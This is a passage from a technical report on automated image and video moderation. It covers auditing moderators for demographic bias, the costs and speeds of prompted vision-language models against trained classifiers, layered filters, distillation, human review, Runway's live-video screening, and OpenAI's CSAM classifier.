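Comparing more groups requires more images per group. Seven groups make 21 pairs, so at a 5% significance threshold about one pair would seem to differ by chance even if the moderator treated all the groups alike. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 21, which raises the number of images needed to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 2% one from about 1,140 to about 2,180 per group.

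The team should count the edited pairs in which the moderator flagged only one version, because the other pairs don't show which group it treats worse. If it flags only the woman in 30 pairs and only the man in 10, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Matched images show whether the moderator reacts to a person's group, but not how many people this affects, because groups may post different kinds of pictures. A team therefore also needs to measure false positive rates by group on a random sample of live uploads.

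### Fixing the gaps

With a prompted model, the team should first check whether the gap comes from the policy or the model. The team can rerun the matched images with a version of the rule that treats everyone alike. If the gap disappears, the wording of the rule caused it, and the policy team can decide whether to keep the difference. A neutral nudity rule could permit all bare chests or prohibit them all, and either choice would change what users may post.

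If the gap remains, the team can ask the model about each visible precondition separately and compare the yes-scores across groups. This may show, for example, that the model identifies the clothing correctly but labels a woman's pose "sexual" more often than a man's. The team could then replace "sexual" with something more concrete. CLUE's correction for expectations from language wouldn't help, because it uses a score computed without the image, so the correction is the same for every group.

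The team can easily try telling the model to ignore gender or race, but it should rerun the audit before trusting the new prompt, because Chance and Chang found that explicit definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions. Another model may also have a smaller gap between groups under the same policy.

Reducing unequal error rates in a trained classifier usually requires different training data. For a nudity detector, that means more safe pictures of women in everyday situations and more unsafe pictures of men, so that a woman's face no longer predicts the label. Retraining a detector like LAION's takes little compute because only the small network on top of CLIP has to change. If the labels are biased, adding more from the same labellers will not help, and the team will have to relabel the images under clearer rules.

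Retraining can make a classifier less accurate on images from other sources. Riccio and colleagues tried to reduce errors on art by fine-tuning their three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography. Accuracy rose above 95% on held-out images from both sources, but the share of removed contemporary works that Private Detector passed fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. A team that retrains a classifier to reduce a gender gap should likewise test it on images from a source not used in training.

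Guard models that follow a written policy allow both approaches. A team could also adapt the paired training that Song and colleagues used for policy changes. The training would show the model two images that differ only in the person's group and penalize any difference in score where the policy requires the same verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this for image moderation.

A platform could equalize false positive rates without retraining by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it would have to guess the gender or race of everyone in every picture. Some of those guesses would be wrong, and raising a group's threshold would also let through more unsafe images of its members.

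## Cost, speed and using both methods together

A trained classifier costs more to set up than a prompted model but usually much less to run. The cheaper choice therefore depends mostly on how many images a platform moderates before its policy changes.

### Prices and speeds on one scale

Developers publish speeds and prices in different units, so the table converts them to seconds and dollars, assuming an A100 graphics processor costs $2 an hour. The LlavaGuard speed comes from Helff and colleagues, the CLUE speeds from Wang and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

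| Moderator | Published | Hardware | Seconds per image or post | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 2024 | One A100 | 0.075 | $0.04 |
| CLUE with InternVL2-8B | 2025 | One A100 | 22.23 | $12 |
| CLUE with LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 2025 | One A100 | 42.71 | $24 |
| CLUE with InternVL2-76B | 2025 | Four A100s | 101.83 | $226 |
| Gemma 4, full Bluesky policy | 2026 | Self-hosted | 1.2 | $0.68 per processor |
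| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Google's service | – | $6.50 to $12.25 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | OpenAI's service | – | $4.25 to $15.75 |

Each run through ModerationBench's 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49 with Gemini and $17 to $63 with GPT-5.6. The price rose with the amount of policy text in the prompt, so the upper figures are better estimates for a full policy. Many of the posts contain no image, and those with images probably cost more than the average post.

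Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with only the label descriptions, so using the full policy took about a quarter longer. Even on eight processors at $2 an hour each, Gemma would cost about $5.40 per 1,000 posts with the full policy, less than half of Gemini's price. At 49 posts a minute, Gemma finished a post every 1.2 seconds on average, but each post may have taken longer if Gemma processed several at once.

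Prompting with past decisions instead of written rules made the open models over six times slower and roughly tripled the commercial models' cost and running time.

LlavaGuard-0.5B is about 300 times as fast as CLUE's fastest version on the same kind of processor, but a larger LlavaGuard model missed about three quarters of the violations when tested on CLUE's rules.

CLUE's written reasoning accounts for about a quarter of its running time. Without the reasoning, the version with InternVL2-8B takes 16.74 seconds per image instead of 22.23, but is five percentage points less accurate.

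If human labellers earn $15 an hour, Wang and colleagues' claim that CLUE costs far less than human labelling holds for the two smaller models but not for InternVL2-76B, the most accurate one. A human judgement that takes 10 to 30 seconds costs about 4 to 12.5 cents in wages, while CLUE costs 1 or 2 cents per image with the smaller models and about 23 cents with InternVL2-76B.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a ready-made, trained model for classifying text and images that is free up to a rate limit. The model returns a score for each of its categories, so a platform whose rules resemble those categories could try it before paying for anything else.

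### People and models judging the same videos

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared professional reviewers with six prompted models on cost and accuracy in *AI vs. Human Moderators*. They work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. Their test used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 for each of three topics: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. About 55% of the videos belonged to the category being tested, and the researchers counted these as risky.

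Reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video. The models got the same portion, along with the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript. Gemini received the video file, while GPT and Llama received still frames taken where the shot changed. The models answered yes/no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol, and one "yes" was enough to flag it.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
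|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Human reviewers cost 35 times as much as Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and made fewer errors, but the comparison favours them because the models were scored against the reviewers' own labels. The reviewers' score comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample of their work. Any reviewer errors outside that sample stayed in the labels and could make a model's correct answer look wrong. In one error that the senior colleague caught, the reviewer had passed a video about a fictional serial killer that all six models had correctly flagged.

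The more expensive models did not perform better. GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and had a slightly lower F1. Llama was the most expensive model even though its weights are free to download, because Levi and colleagues had to pay for the processor time to run it. They suspect that commercial providers run their models more efficiently.

Images accounted for $381 of GPT-4o's $419 cost, but its overall F1 was 0.87 with or without them. Including images raised Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite's F1 from 0.86 to 0.91, mostly on content about death, injury and war. A platform that moderates videos or captioned posts should therefore test whether its model needs every frame.

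Levi and colleagues suggest using a model to screen videos before people review them. The precision and recall of Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite imply that it flagged about 900 of the 1,500 videos, including 17% of the safe ones. If people reviewed only those 900, the total cost would fall from $974 to about $610. Recall would be about 92%, assuming the model and the reviewers make independent errors.

The saving would be larger on a stream with fewer unsafe videos. If only 2.7% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 290 of 1,500, and the total cost would be about $217. Most of the flags would be wrong, but people would still have far fewer videos to watch.

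### When training pays for itself

Suppose a platform spends $5,000 on training labels. At $15 an hour, that would pay for two 30-second judgements on each of 20,000 images. Suppose also that a prompted model costs 1 cent per image and the trained classifier costs 0.1 cents, a saving of $0.009. The number of images needed to recover the cost of the labels is

$$N = \frac{F}{c_p - c_t} = \frac{5{,}000}{0.010 - 0.001} \approx 556{,}000$$

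where $F$ is the cost of the labels, and $c_p$ and $c_t$ are the costs per image of the prompted model and the trained classifier. The calculation leaves out test labels, because both methods need them.

If a policy change requires a completely new set of training labels, the platform has to moderate another 556,000 images to recover the cost. With such a change every 180 days, the results would be:

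| Images per day | Days to recover $5,000 | Net saving over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 556 | −$3,380 |
| 10,000 | 56 | $11,200 |
| 100,000 | 6 | $157,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 | $805,000 |

A site with Bluesky's volume, about half a million image posts a day, would recover the cost of the labels in just over a day. A site with 1,000 images a day would lose money on every set of labels. A smaller policy change might need only $1,000 of new labels, which a site would recover after about 111,000 images.

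The break-even point is sensitive to the price of prompting. If that price fell from 1 cent to half a cent per image, the saving would fall to 0.4 cents per image, and the platform would need 1.25 million images to break even.

The assumed 0.1 cents for the trained classifier also depends on volume. At $2 an hour, running an A100 all day costs $48. That is about 0.01 cents per image for a site that checks 500,000 images a day, but 4.8 cents per image for one that checks 1,000, which is more than the prompted model costs. A small site would have to rent the A100 only when needed, run the classifier on cheaper hardware, or use a free service.

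Human review of false positives can also cost more than a trained classifier saves. On random Bluesky posts, the guard model Shieldstral flagged 34% at its default threshold, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 4 to 12.5 cents per review, checking the extra flags would add 1.3 to 3.9 cents per post moderated, while the trained classifier saves only 0.9 cents.

### A cheap filter before a vision-language model

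A platform can run a small classifier on every image and send only the suspicious ones to a VLM. If the classifier costs $c_1$ per image, the VLM costs $c_2$, and the classifier sends on a share $q$ of the images, the average cost per image is

$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

If a classifier costs 0.1 cents per image, a VLM costs 1 cent, and the classifier sends 10% of images to the VLM, the average cost is 0.2 cents per image, 80% less than using the VLM alone. If 2.7% of images are unsafe and the classifier catches 95% of them, it can wrongly send about 8% of the safe images to the VLM and still stay within that 10%.

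The price is lower recall, because an unsafe image has to get past both stages to be flagged. If the filter's recall is 0.95 and the VLM's is 0.90, and their errors are independent, the combined recall is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

or about 86%. If the filter misses only images that the VLM would also have missed, recall stays at 90%. If the two never miss the same image, it falls to 85%. The filter therefore needs a low threshold. Raising its recall to 0.99 would bring the combined figure to about 89%, though more safe images would reach the VLM.

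The filter also has to cover the whole policy. If it detects only nudity, most violent images will never reach the VLM, however well its prompt describes violence. Similarly, when the platform adds a rule, the team can put it in the VLM's prompt the same day, but the filter may keep approving images that break it. Sending every image to the VLM until the filter is retrained would avoid this, at a higher cost. The team should also regularly send the VLM a random sample of the images the filter approved, and have people label some of them.

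OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a layered system for an image generator. Safety classifiers first check each request and refuse those that break the policy, which saves the computation of generating an image for them. A multimodal model then checks the generated output and any images the user supplied. OpenAI trained this model to reason about content policies, so both stages use trained models and the system doesn't show how well a prompted model would work in the second.

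Running a first stage on embeddings instead of images is another way to reduce its cost. According to Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, one version of Google's Content Safety API, which helps companies find images of child abuse, works this way. Companies generate the embeddings with their own code, which improves privacy, and the smaller inputs make the service faster and better suited to large volumes.

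### Using a vision-language model to label training data

A platform can also pay for the VLM once, by having it label a training set for a small classifier. This is a form of distillation, or training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest doing this with CLUE but do not test it.

Labelling 100,000 images with CLUE and InternVL2-8B would take one A100 about 26 days and cost about $1,235. Gemini 3.5 Flash with a full policy would cost about the same. Two human judgements per image would cost between $8,300 and $25,000 in wages.

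If the labels cost $1,225 instead of $5,000, the break-even point falls from 556,000 images to about 136,000. Policy changes also become cheaper, because the team can rewrite the prompt, run the VLM on its stored images again and retrain the classifier. This works only if the stored images include enough violations of the new rule. A platform that had never received a certain kind of scam image, for example, would have to find or generate some.

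As with SafeAtlas Guard, the small classifier will learn any mistake that the VLM makes consistently in its labels. People should therefore check a sample of those labels for each rule before training the classifier.

A team could combine distillation with a filter by having the VLM label the filter's training data and then judge the images that the filter sends on. If the filter learned the VLM's weaknesses, the two would tend to miss the same images. The combined system's recall could then stay close to the VLM's own, but the filter would not correct any of the VLM's errors.

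### Human review of uncertain cases

Human review can become the largest expense. At 12.5 cents per review, checking 8% of all images costs as much as running a prompted model on every image at 1 cent each. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged about 3% of random Bluesky posts, so reviewing all its flags would cost 0.1 to 0.4 cents per post moderated, which is less than the cost of running the model.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that Google's Content Safety API gives images a higher review priority the more likely they are to show abuse. Reviewers who can't check everything can then start with the most likely cases. But an unusual kind of violation might always get a low priority, so they should also spend some time checking randomly chosen images.

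Review also needs software for queues, records, appeals and reports to authorities. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop, a free tool that provides these. ROOST develops Coop, so this isn't an independent assessment, but a free tool removes one fixed cost for small platforms.

### Runway's screening of live video

Runway makes AI models that generate video. Normally, it can check a finished video before showing it to the user. With live generation, the user sees each frame almost as soon as the model produces it. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the system that Runway designed and tested for this in September 2026:

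1. Safety classifiers check the user's prompt and any images before generation starts.
2. During the stream, Runway sends frames to a moderation model and stops the stream if the model finds a problem.
3. Runway checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks harmless alone may not be harmless in context.

The moderation model is CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi. It is a LoRA fine-tune of a version of Gemma 4, which makes it a guard model rather than a prompted general-purpose one. This version of Gemma has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at each step, so it runs about as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model.

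CoPE-B's reviews take less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the worst content. Borderline inputs sometimes got through, and prohibited content such as a woman's nipples then appeared briefly before the stream stopped.

The user may see such content for longer than the review takes. If Runway sampled one frame a second, for example, a violation could be on screen for almost a second before the model received it, and the review would take another half second. Some reviews also take longer than the average. The test shows that the system is fast, but McDowell doesn't report CoPE-B's error rates.

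A small or efficient trained model suits live video better because both delay and volume matter. With CLUE's fastest version, a violation would stay on screen for more than 20 seconds. At one frame a second, an hour of video needs 3,600 checks, which would cost about $36 at 1 cent each. The same hour would cost about 15 cents at LlavaGuard-0.5B's estimated rate. A prompted model could still do the final check, when the user can wait a little longer.

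### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Companies usually look for child sexual abuse images with hash matching and trained classifiers. Hash matching compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known images. It is cheap but can't find new images, so companies use classifiers to find those. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial classifiers that do this.

Approved organizations can use OpenAI's child sexual abuse material (CSAM) detection tool, released in November 2026, for free. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abuse images. An image flagged by the new tool would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing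 tool.

Suppose the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse. The new classifier would flag 520 and still find about 200. Reviewers would see 320 harmless images instead of 800, and precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Showing reviewers fewer harmless images saves them time and spares users from having strangers inspect their private photographs.

OpenAI compared the classifier with its own earlier tool and not with a prompted VLM, so the result doesn't show that training works better than prompting for this task. Early users reported other results:

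- The AI media company fal said that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images.
- The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which makes moderation software, said that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

These figures measure precision at a high threshold, enforcement, and recall on one kind of image, so they can't be compared. ROOST adds that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video, that it performs worse on images of the youngest children, and that its precision may be very different on live uploads than on test images.

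A trained classifier still makes sense for detecting child sexual abuse images. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that possessing these images is a crime in most of the world. A platform can't simply collect examples to test prompts on, whereas OpenAI had access to past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The basic rule against these images also changes much less often than a platform's rules on nudity or rudeness, so the labels stay useful for longer. Many companies can also share one classifier, which spreads the cost of building it.

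A person still has to make the decision. Organizations that want OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report abuse to the center. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes a similar process, with hash matching, a trained classifier and manual review of everything flagged. Runway sent the center 516 reports in 2025.

### Choosing a method

The volumes in the table follow from the prices assumed above, so a team should recalculate them with its own.

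| Condition | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 images a day | Prompting, or a free classifier if its categories fit | Training labels would take about a year and a half to pay for themselves |
| A policy that changes before the labels have paid for themselves | Prompting | New rules need a new prompt and test labels, but no new training labels |
| A stable policy, reliable labels and 100,000 or more images a day | Training | The labels pay for themselves within about a week |
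| Live video that needs a verdict in under a second | Training a small or efficient model | Slow checks leave violations on screen, and every hour needs thousands of checks |
| Images that are illegal to possess | A classifier trained by an organization with lawful access, plus human review | Platforms can't collect examples to test their own prompts |
| A high volume of mostly harmless images and a detailed policy | Both: a cheap filter, then a VLM | The VLM checks only a small share of the images |
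| A high volume and a stable policy, but few human labels | Both: a VLM labels the training data for a small classifier | The platform pays for the VLM once per training set instead of once per upload |
| Serious consequences for a wrong verdict, such as a ban or a police report | Either method, plus human review | A person can correct a false positive before it harms the user |
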